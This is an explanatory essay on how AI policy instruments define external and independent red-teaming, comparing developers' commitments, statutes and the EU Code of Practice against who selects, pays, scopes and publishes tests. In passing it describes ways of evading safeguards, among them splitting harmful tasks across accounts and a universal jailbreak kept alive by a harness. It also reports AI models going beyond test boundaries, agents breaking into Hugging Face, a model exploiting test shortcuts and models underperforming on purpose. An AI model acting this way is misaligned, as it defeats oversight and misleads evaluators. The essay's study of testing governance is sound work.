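# What counts as external or independent red-teaming in AI policy instruments

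## Red-teaming, policy instruments and the conditions of a test

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as attackers and try to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its makers can fix weaknesses before real attackers find them. AI companies borrowed it from computer security, where firms have long hired experts to break into their networks. AI developers red-team their models in-house, and some also bring in outsiders. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

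Governments increasingly expect outside testing. Their expectations, and developers' own promises, appear in policy instruments: voluntary commitments, codes of practice, statutes and official guidance. The drafters of these instruments refer to "external", "independent" or "third-party" testers, but they do not all mean the same thing. A hired security firm, a government institute and an uninvited academic are all outsiders to the developer, yet they work under very different terms, which affect what they can find and what the public hears of it.

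### Red-teaming, capability evaluation and auditing

One much-quoted definition comes from the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weak points in an AI system, with testers often working with the developer. The definition leaves open who employs the red team.

Capability evaluation differs from red-teaming. It measures what a model can do, such as whether it knows enough to guide someone through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process that starts with capability evaluation. If a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability, the developer adds protections and then assesses whether they work. Red-teaming belongs mostly to this second stage, which involves what the Forum calls "structured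 attempts to circumvent model safeguards". The results of the two stages can differ completely. Weak protections may be harmless on a model with little capability but are a serious problem on a very capable one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Suppose a developer claims that a human reviews every flagged conversation within a day. An auditor would check the review times in the developer's records, while a red-teamer would try to hold a harmful conversation that never gets flagged.

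Red-teaming, evaluation and auditing overlap in practice. Brundage and colleagues want adversarial testing at the core of any audit that concerns misuse, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites the US cybersecurity agency CISA for the view that red-teaming is one part of a wider programme of testing and evaluation. But a developer can meet some duties to "evaluate" or "audit" a model without anyone red-teaming it.

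### Safeguards and access

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop misuse of a model. Developers usually combine several. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. An attacker has to get past all of these, but can sometimes avoid them, for example by splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and sending them from several accounts.

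These layers need different tests. A tester wants generous access and unlimited queries to attack the refusals and filters thoroughly. But the tester has to look like any other customer when testing the account monitoring, because special treatment would spoil the result. Brundage and colleagues point out this conflict and add that outside testers have rarely examined the account-level controls.

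Access comes in grades:

- **Black-box access** lets the tester send inputs and read outputs, as a customer would.
- **Grey-box access** adds a partial view of the workings, such as the model's written-out reasoning or the probabilities behind its word choices.
- **White-box access** opens the internals: the weights (the numbers that training has set), the architecture and the activations, which are the values the network computes as it runs.

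Separately from these grades, a developer may share documents, source code, training details or a helpful-only model, a version with few or no trained refusals. When a protected model fails to help with a weapon, the tester cannot tell whether it lacked the knowledge or refused to use it. A helpful-only model lets the tester measure the ability first, then measure the protection on the normal version.

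An adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and changes the attack until it works or they run out of time, queries, money or skill. A safeguard that blocks every attack on a fixed list may still fail against an adaptive attacker, so the value of a red-team test depends heavily on how free the tester was to adapt the attack and what resources they had.

### An external test, step by step

A developer about to release a model may want outsiders to attack its safeguards against helping with biological weapons, but there is no standard procedure for such a test. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluations almost always run under confidential contracts that the two sides negotiate case by case.

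The developer decides whether to have an outside test at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's policy as providing for evaluation by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's as providing for work with third parties "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades a developer framework that offers outside stress-testing of safeguards only where the developer judges that a deployment warrants it and good testers are available. It gives that framework 25% for third-party replication of its evaluations. If the developer goes ahead with a test, it also picks the tester, and it can pass over a severe critic without telling anyone.

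The developer and the tester then agree on a contract that covers the fee, the risks and products to test, the handling of secrets and the right to publish. The developer has most of the leverage because the tester cannot begin without its consent. It can limit the work to biology, for example, or to the chat product and not the programming interface, and it can require that the contract's existence be kept confidential.

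**Access.** The developer gives the tester access to the model through an account or a special connection. It decides which version the tester sees, how many queries they may send, whether they also get a helpful-only model or any internal documents, and how long testing lasts. Brundage and colleagues report that testing windows rarely exceed a few weeks and are often only days long. Developers sometimes update the model during a test, which can invalidate earlier results.

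During testing, the testers write prompts, automate the promising ones, record which attacks succeed and judge whether the output would help a criminal. They have more freedom at this step than at any other, but they must still stay within the agreed scope. One red-teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described receiving a list of keywords and discussing only those, with no broader goal to talk about. A team restricted in this way may work carefully and still never try the most important attack.

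Developers usually want to review a red-teaming report before it is published, with good reason. The testers may have misunderstood the system, and a full description of a working attack could help others repeat it. But a developer allowed to remove confidential information could also start removing unfavorable findings. For evaluators who work inside a developer's offices, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer only a narrow right of redaction. The evaluator keeps editorial control, the power to decide what the report concludes, and tells readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Ordinary contracts don't have to include such terms.

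The public often learns of a test from the developer's system card, a document that describes a model's behaviour and risks. Some cards mention outside testers without naming them or describing their methods. *Audit Cards* (2025) provides a checklist of what a reader would need to know: which parts of the system the test covered, how much time and computing power the testers had, and whether the timeline allowed comprehensive testing. A developer that controls publication can leave out all of this information.

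Finally, the developer decides which weaknesses to fix, whether to delay the release, and whether to invite the testers back. In conventional security testing, the two sides often go through several rounds of attack and repair. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety issues in AI models before release and that developers then addressed them. But if nobody attacks the repaired safeguards, the test report covers only the system as it was before the repairs.

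### Five conditions

The developer could decide something important at every one of these steps. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe the same pattern across the industry: developers largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Sorting the steps by the decision at stake gives five conditions of a test:

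1. **Who selects the tester**, including who decides that a test will happen.
2. **Who pays**, whether by fee, grant or public budget.
3. **What access and time the tester gets**, including documents and helpful-only models.
4. **Who sets the scope**, meaning the risks, products and methods that the test may cover.
5. **Who controls publication**, from editorial control of the report to the decision to release it.

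These conditions can vary separately. A regulator could choose the tester and make the developer pay. A charity could fund a tester who takes no money from any developer but still needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model.

### Why "external" and "independent" come apart

First-party testing is done by the developer, second-party testing by someone the developer contracts, and third-party testing by someone independent of the developer. A familiar objection to relying on first-party testing is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

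Hiring a contractor addresses only part of that objection. Suppose a developer pays a security firm to attack a new model for three weeks. The firm's skilled testers get a helpful-only version alongside the normal one, choose their own methods, and find a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filters nearly every time. Under the contract, the developer owns their forty-page report. It mostly fixes the vulnerability, then states in its system card that external experts tested the safeguards and that it acted on their findings.

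All of that is true, and the test may well have made the model safer. But outsiders cannot learn how easily the attack worked or what "most of the hole" left open, and the firm is not allowed to tell them. If the developer had written that the experts found nothing serious, the firm could not have contradicted it in public. The firm is external, but it is not independent in payment, selection or publication.

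A university researcher who attacks the public version of the model uninvited is more independent than the firm but probably sees less of the model. She chose the target herself, the developer pays her nothing, and no contract stops her from publishing. But she has only black-box access, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), drawing on earlier research, treats as insufficient for many rigorous audits. She also risks losing her account or receiving a legal threat.

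Everyday usage makes the scheme harder still to apply. The Frontier Model Forum uses "third-party assessment" to include work by outsiders who add expertise or staff to a developer's own testing, but an outsider hired by the developer is a second party in the sense above. Readers can therefore conclude little from the word "third-party" in an instrument until they check the five conditions.

### Four kinds of instrument and their legal force

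A **voluntary commitment** is a promise by a developer, typically made in a published safety framework or a statement by its chief executive. It creates no statutory duty to test, and the developer can usually rewrite it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the developer with access like an employee's. This is a large commitment, but the companies still decide how to interpret it.

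A **code of practice** falls between a voluntary promise and a law. Signing the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the EU AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign. Those that sign and comply can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

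A **statute** binds everyone it covers, but statutes vary widely in what they require. Kalkar and colleagues describe two American examples from 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 813 creates an official designation for verification organisations but does not require any developer to use one. Bills that a legislature has not passed have no force.

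**Official guidance** is advice from a public body. In *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presents advice from an international network of government bodies to outside evaluators. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada urges evaluators to maximise transparency by default. Ignoring such advice is not illegal, but the advice can gain legal force later if a statute or contract refers to it.

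Independent testing is still the exception in these instruments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions fall into both groups because the instrument offers a choice. Much of the independent assessment comes from older rules on financial supervision and data protection.

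Where instruments do call for outsiders, there are five competing views of who qualifies. The least demanding is that the tester need only come from outside the company. A stricter view, which the EU code reflects in its phrase "independent external evaluators", is that the tester must be free of the developer's money and control. Supporters of mandatory auditing want the law to require independent audits and provide for oversight of the auditors. Others think governments should test the models themselves, as the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already do. Still others care most about how testers are selected, and think a developer should not choose its own.

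## The view that a tester from outside the company is enough

On the least demanding of the five views, external testing means testing by people who are not on the developer's staff. The developer can choose them, pay them, decide what they see, and read their report before anyone else. A virologist hired for a week counts as an external tester, and so does a nonprofit that tests every model the developer makes. Outsiders matter on this view because they know things, or think of attacks, that the developer's staff do not.

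Most voluntary instruments on AI testing call for little more than a tester from outside the company, and California's main statute on advanced AI requires less. Developers defend this standard on practical grounds, some of which are strong.

### Why developers want to arrange the tests

The Frontier Model Forum reports that few outside organisations can test advanced models rigorously and securely, and that few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity. A rule that excluded anyone with a tie to a developer would leave even fewer qualified testers.

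Security is a more serious worry. Testers often need a helpful-only model, which will answer almost any harmful request, and a tester could let it leak. The Forum therefore wants testers to prove that they can protect sensitive access before they receive it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had found incidents in their cyber evaluations where a model went beyond the intended test boundaries. But keeping the work in-house does not remove this danger. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that same summer.

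Developers also have trade secrets to protect. A tester may work for several rivals, and what it learns at one company could help another. The Forum proposes giving testers "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. The difficulty is that, under this view, the developer judges what is necessary.

A developer with contracts and secure accounts already in place can also start an outside test as soon as a candidate model is ready, while a public body might need months to appoint a tester. But the developer also sets the release date, so much of the time pressure is its own choice. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give the biology-testing nonprofit SecureBio five business days to test its model Astra before release, and that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got four days.

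The best argument for this view is that the developer knows where to look for weaknesses, because its staff have watched the model through training and already know some of them. The Forum suggests giving red-teamers a list of known vulnerabilities so that they don't spend time rediscovering them.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a good example. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its researchers tried to retrain the model to reach a dangerous level of skill in biology or hacking, to see whether a criminal could do the same. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment or know-how to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks instead. Their comments led to changes in the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which recommendations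 it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

An outsider with an ordinary customer account could not have done that review, but the reviewers could judge only the experiment OpenAI chose to run and the evidence it chose to share.

These are good reasons to vet testers, protect secrets and share the developer's knowledge, but much weaker reasons to let the developer pick the qualified tester it prefers or approve the final report. A tester can keep a model secure without giving the developer a veto over the conclusions. Defenders of the view that an outside tester is enough must therefore also argue that developers will mostly use their control well, or that nobody else could take over part of it without slowing the work or weakening security.

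### Three purposes for an outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum classifies third-party assessments by purpose, and its categories show how the same promise of "external testing" can lead to very different work.

**Confirmation** means checking the developer's own evaluations. The outsider may rerun a test, especially where the result fell just short of a danger threshold. They may check whether the test measures the right thing, for instance whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only skill at solving puzzles. Or they may review the whole argument for releasing the model based on the test results, looking for gaps such as assuming that a danger does not exist because nobody has found it. The Forum concedes that a document review covers a safeguard's intended design and may miss how it works in practice.

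**Robustness** means testing the developer's safety claims with different methods, which the outsider usually chooses. This includes red-teaming of safeguards, in which testers try to get around the model's refusals, weaken them over a long conversation, or find phrasings that the filters miss, such as an unusual notation for a chemical. The Forum says the testing should fit the likely attacker. A model for a few approved customers needs testing against sophisticated attackers, while a widely available one also needs testing against unskilled people who keep trying.

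**Supplementation** means adding expertise or staff to the developer's own team. For example, a biosecurity specialist might help design a test that the developer then runs and keeps to itself. The Forum says this work is less about evaluating safety claims than about filling gaps in what the developer can do.

A developer that hires the specialist has used a third party in the Forum's sense, even if no outsider has attacked any of its safeguards. The Forum also accepts internal assessors for open-ended assessments if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that normally run the tests.

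The Forum's report describes practices that its members use or have considered. It doesn't give figures for how often members use each kind of assessment, so readers can't tell whether adversarial testing by outsiders is routine or rare among them. The report does acknowledge that red-teaming has limits. Results depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release, when many different attackers try the system.

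### The wording of the instruments

The view entered American policy in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas including misuse and national security. They also promise a testing programme that includes "drawing on independent domain experts" for every major public release within scope.

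The White House commitments list the subjects to be tested: biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the control of physical systems, self-copying, and bias. But they do not define "external" or "independent", and they set no minimum for time, access or the number of testers, so a company could comply by paying a chemist for an afternoon. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

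Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful" than the best models of mid-2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. This leaves out a specialised biology model that is weaker overall, even though it could be more dangerous in its own field.

The commitments are firmer on public disclosure. The companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of adversarial testing, though they could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. They also promised bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses. These incentives reach outsiders the developer has not picked, but only after the system is available to them.

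President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed in October 2023. Its definition of red-teaming did not specify who employs the red team. The order mainly required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government, which did not change who ran the tests. This duty ended when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* notes.

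In the same month, the G7 governments published the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They asked developers to combine internal testing with independent external testing, and named red-teaming as one method. "Independent" describes the testing and not just the experts, which sounds stricter than the American wording. But the governments set no criteria for independence, and developers report on their own compliance. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes working with more than 100 external red-teamers before it launched GPT-4o. They spoke 45 languages, came from 29 countries and had access to successive versions of the model over several months. The effort was substantial, but OpenAI both assembled the team and wrote the account of its work.

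The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 kept more discretion. They agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations where appropriate, and named independent evaluators and governments as possible sources. They also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in their safety process, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

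Two months later, the US standards agency NIST published its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), voluntary guidance for companies of all kinds. NIST recommends both internal and external evaluation, but it accepts assessors from within the company if they did not build the system. This follows an old auditing principle that people should not check their own work. It helps catch problems the developers would overlook, but it does not address the employer's interest in a good result.

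California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the only statute in this group. Large developers must publish a safety framework and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to use any. The act does penalize developers for violating their own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites fines of up to $1 million and adds that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law may therefore give developers a reason to make vaguer promises, since a firm commitment to outside red-teaming creates a legal risk that they can avoid by promising to consult outsiders where appropriate.

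The newest and shortest instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump in September 2026. It is voluntary and fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four layers of control. In the third, each company promises to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

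That is a promise of an audit, which may not include an attack. Under the text, an assessor could establish that a filter is switched on, that it flags what its designers meant it to flag and that staff respond to the alerts, without trying to beat it. An assessor could also decide that only a red-team exercise would answer the question.

The signatories also did not settle who counts as independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to work out standards themselves. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns. In December 2026 the companies agreed with administration officials to "hire an external auditor" by the end of that month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.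 Under that wording, each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

The table sets these instruments against the five conditions of a test.

| Instrument | Who selects | Who pays | Access and time | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Listed risks, for models beyond the 2023 frontier | Developer publishes results and may withhold dangerous details |
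| Executive Order 14110, 2023 (revoked) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The most powerful models | Developer reports results to the government |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Broad list of risks | Developer reports publicly |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Severe risks | Developer explains outsiders' role, if any |
| NIST AI 600-1, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Risks of generative AI | Advice only |
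| SB 53, 2025 | Developer, if it uses anyone | Not stated | Not stated | Catastrophic risks | Developer discloses how far third parties took part |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Developer | Developer | Not stated | Controls, monitoring and detection | Auditor reports to a committee of the board |

When an instrument doesn't specify a term, the developer decides it, because the developer holds the model. The column on access and time is blank for every instrument, and those terms most affect whether a red team finds anything. The Accord's signatories promised less about publication than the companies did in 2023. Under the Accord's fourth layer, an independent board committee receives the auditor's reports, but none of the four layers includes a promise to publish them.

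### OpenAI's terms and guidance

OpenAI has published more than most developers about how it works with outside testers, so its documents are the best evidence of what "terms the developer arranges" means in practice. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* describes three kinds of work: evaluations that outsiders run with their own methods, reviews of OpenAI's methods, such as the one for gpt-oss, and "probing" by subject experts. In the probing, specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes probing from red-teaming, which attacks specific safeguards.

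OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It says it does this to check confidentiality and factual accuracy.

OpenAI has published extracts from the contracts, and their terms go beyond that purpose. Under one clause, a tester may use its work in research publications only if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. The clause sets no limit on the grounds for refusal. Confidential information includes the tester's own work product and the terms of the contract. Another extract lets researchers publish results from versions that OpenAI has released to the public, but requires approval for results from unreleased versions. Confidentiality ends after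 two years for most information, but not for trade secrets.

These clauses directly affect safeguard testing. Developers do not normally release helpful-only models. A researcher bound by the second clause would need OpenAI's permission to disclose what a model can do without its refusals, probably for two years, by which time newer models would have replaced it. OpenAI can fairly answer that it has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, three organisations that test advanced models. Those reports show that approval is possible, but not how often OpenAI has refused it or asked for changes.

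OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to state which claim they are testing, such as how capable a model is, how well its safeguards hold up, or how it compares with other models. Each claim needs a different set-up. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the chance to retry. In hacking tests by the British AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising when the budget ran out. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should present such a score as a result for that budget rather than as the model's limit.

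OpenAI says that safeguard testing "should match the adversary". If a developer claims that a model resists expert criminals, the testers should mount the strongest attack such criminals could credibly carry out. OpenAI illustrates this with the Institute's test of GPT-5.5. The Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that kept the jailbreak working from one turn to the next. A red team that only typed prompts could have missed how serious the weakness was. OpenAI also cautions that testing with an unrealistically large budget can make a weakness look worse than it is.

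The playbook also lists problems that can spoil a result. The model may have seen the answers in training, refused the task, deliberately performed badly because it recognised a test, or cheated. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that it had exploited shortcuts in some of the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

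This advice is demanding, and following it would produce a much better report than the one-line mentions common in system cards, but it covers only method. OpenAI wants reports to state the claim, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities and the checks for errors. The list omits who chose the tester, who paid and who approved the text.

OpenAI came closer to those questions in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that it would let companies and nonprofits assess its models during training as well as before and after release, sometimes for weeks or months. It named four areas for their work:

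- the safety case, meaning the argument that a model is safe enough, for training, internal use and public release
- critical safeguards, in both internal and public use
- capabilities in chemistry, biology, hacking and self-improvement
- investigations of serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions

OpenAI also published seven principles. They include using competent, independent evaluators, agreeing on a question for each assessment, and giving evaluators the access that question requires, within the limits of law, security and intellectual property. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers accept similar delays. The guidance involves outsiders earlier in development and includes independence as a principle, but OpenAI and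 the assessors must still agree on the question before work begins.

### How developers' promises score

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has measured how much developers promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

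Total scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores. The gap between the median and this hypothetical company was widest in governance, which includes audit and transparency, where the scores were 20% and 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

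The frameworks repeatedly use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", often when describing the most important decisions. The researchers conclude that vague wording makes it hard for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to show that it has broken a promise. They also found that some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear explanation.

The study's researchers acknowledge that they scored documents rather than conduct, looked for the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and had to use judgement in scoring. A company may do far more outside testing than its framework requires, and OpenAI seems to. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers on safety, that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch, and that it reports their findings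 "where possible and relevant". The scores are best read as a measure of what the public could hold a company to if it stopped doing more than its framework requires.

### The developers' reply

Developers answer that firm rules would be premature. The Frontier Model Forum points out that evaluators have no common technical standards, their methods vary in quality, and results from different testers are hard to compare. If a law required outside testing now, poor testers might do the work, and developers would then have to act on bad findings or explain why they had not. The Forum would rather build accreditation, training and stable funding first. SaferAI's researchers partly agree, allowing that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation.

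OpenAI replied similarly in November 2026, when critics complained that its new embedded evaluators had much narrower access than it had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the company's statement that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The reply is persuasive about method, because nobody could write a good binding procedure for attacking safeguards while the systems change every few months. It is less persuasive about how testers are selected, who approves their reports and how much time they get at minimum, because rules on these do not depend on better science. A developer could already promise to give each tester twenty working days, or to let testers disclose publicly that they were refused access.

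Testers have little leverage to demand such terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the conditions. If a tester turns the work down because the conditions are too tight, the developer can hire someone who accepts them and still truthfully say that outside experts tested the model.

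## The view that a tester must be free of the developer's money and control

A tester can work for another organisation and still depend too much on the developer. A firm that hopes for a second contract may soften its report, and a nonprofit that needs the developer's approval to publish may never be able to publish its most serious finding. People who hold this stricter view want policy instruments to cover the financial and contractual ties between tester and developer, as well as who employs the tester.

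The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice takes this view much further than the American commitments or the G7 code. Its Safety and Security chapter of July 2025 defines an independent evaluator, describes the access and time an evaluator should have, and makes outside evaluation the default before a release. The chapter covers only general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects on public health, safety or security could spread widely through the products that use them.

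### The AI Act's wording

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Developers must evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Article 55 does not specify who should do this testing.

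Annex XI requires developers' technical documentation to describe, "where applicable", measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing", a phrase quoted in CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*. A developer can therefore comply with this wording by having its own staff attack the model.

The duty to bring in outsiders comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, and applies to developers who choose to sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act. The drafters, however, state at the start of the chapter that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer who does not sign has to show compliance some other way, and could argue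 from Annex XI that a good in-house red team is enough.

### The definition, clause by clause

The glossary defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its subsidiaries or associates. The evaluator must also be "otherwise free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations", including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies.

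**Financial dependence** is the most disputable part, because the drafters do not say whether a fee creates it.

**Operational dependence** is also hard to interpret. Anyone who tests an unreleased model relies on the developer for accounts, computing power and technical help, and elsewhere in the chapter the drafters require developers to provide these. Nobody would qualify as independent if the phrase covered access to the model, so it more plausibly covers a tester who could not function without the developer, such as a team that works in the developer's offices under the developer's managers. An embedded evaluator would have to show that its own organisation still directs its work.

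Management dependence would exist, for example, if a developer could appoint the tester's chief executive. The drafters also include subsidiaries and associates, which stops a developer from controlling a tester through another company in its group. They do not define "associates", so it is unclear whether the word covers a large investor or a cloud-computing partner. They also leave out rivals, so a tester that depends on one developer's money could still count as independent when it tests a competitor, even though its funder would gain from a damaging report.

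Freedom from control protects the tester's conclusions and recommendations but does not clearly cover the choice of risks or methods. A developer could restrict both without telling the tester what to conclude. The drafters explain in the glossary that "including", which appears in the final words of the definition, introduces a minimum, so contractual safeguards and a conflict of interest policy are compulsory. They give no standard for judging whether a policy is suitable.

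### Whether a fee creates financial dependence

Suppose a developer pays a testing firm €300,000 for six weeks' work. On a strict reading, the firm is not independent because it depends on the developer for that money. On a looser reading, a firm depends on a customer only if losing the customer would seriously harm it. A firm with annual revenue of €10 million could then accept the job and still be independent, since the fee is 3% of its revenue, but a firm with revenue of €500,000 could not, since the fee is 60%.

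The rest of the chapter supports the looser reading. The drafters wrote "dependence" rather than "payment" or "relationship". They also require developers to give outside evaluators adequate resources, including computing power, which can be expensive. If accepting anything of value created dependence, a developer would disqualify its evaluators by doing what the chapter requires. The phrase "contractual safeguards" also implies that the two sides have a contract. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) likewise refers to evaluators "engaged by" developers, which fits a hired firm, although it does not mention fees.

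But the looser reading sets no threshold, so each developer can decide how much money is too much. The share of a testing firm's revenue that comes from a developer may also be a poor guide to the firm's incentives, because a firm that earns 3% of its income from that developer this year may be hoping for 30% next year.

The strict reading would be simpler to apply, but testers who take no money from developers need another source of income. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small, and developers should pay into a common fund instead. This would weaken the link between a developer's payment and a tester's report, though the money would still come from the industry.

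The strict reading could also reduce outside testing. It shrinks an already small pool of testers, and the drafters excuse developers who cannot find a qualified independent evaluator.

### What an evaluation must involve

In Appendix 3, the drafters set standards for evaluations by the developer's own staff and by outsiders alike.

Appendix 3.2 deals with elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. If the likely misuser is a criminal group with a trained programmer, someone on the evaluation needs to retrain the model or build tools around it as that programmer could. Evaluators must also reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms during a test.

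The drafters do not say how much time or money such an attacker has. Instead, each developer describes the likely attackers in its own risk scenarios. The drafters do describe criminals who try to break in from outside and steal a model as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. That profile applies only to the developer's defences against theft. A similar profile for people who try to jailbreak a model would let outsiders judge whether a red team had a realistic attack budget.

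Appendix 3.3 comes closest to requiring red-teaming of safeguards. Developers must ensure that evaluations assess safeguards "under adversarial pressure", for example when someone jailbreaks the model or retrains it to remove its refusals. How much testing they need depends on how far the release decision relies on the safeguards. A developer needs little safeguard testing for biological risk if its model isn't capable enough in biology to be dangerous, but a lot if the model is capable enough and the developer relies on filters to stop criminals. Developers must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become more or less effective, which matters because attackers keep learning after the release.

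Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The drafters suggest signs of this, such as a relevant doctorate, a widely used evaluation method or three years' work in the field. The developer must provide:

- adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a helpful-only version, its written-out reasoning, its activations and its gradients, which testers can use to search for effective attacks
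- information such as past test results, relevant training data and the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins
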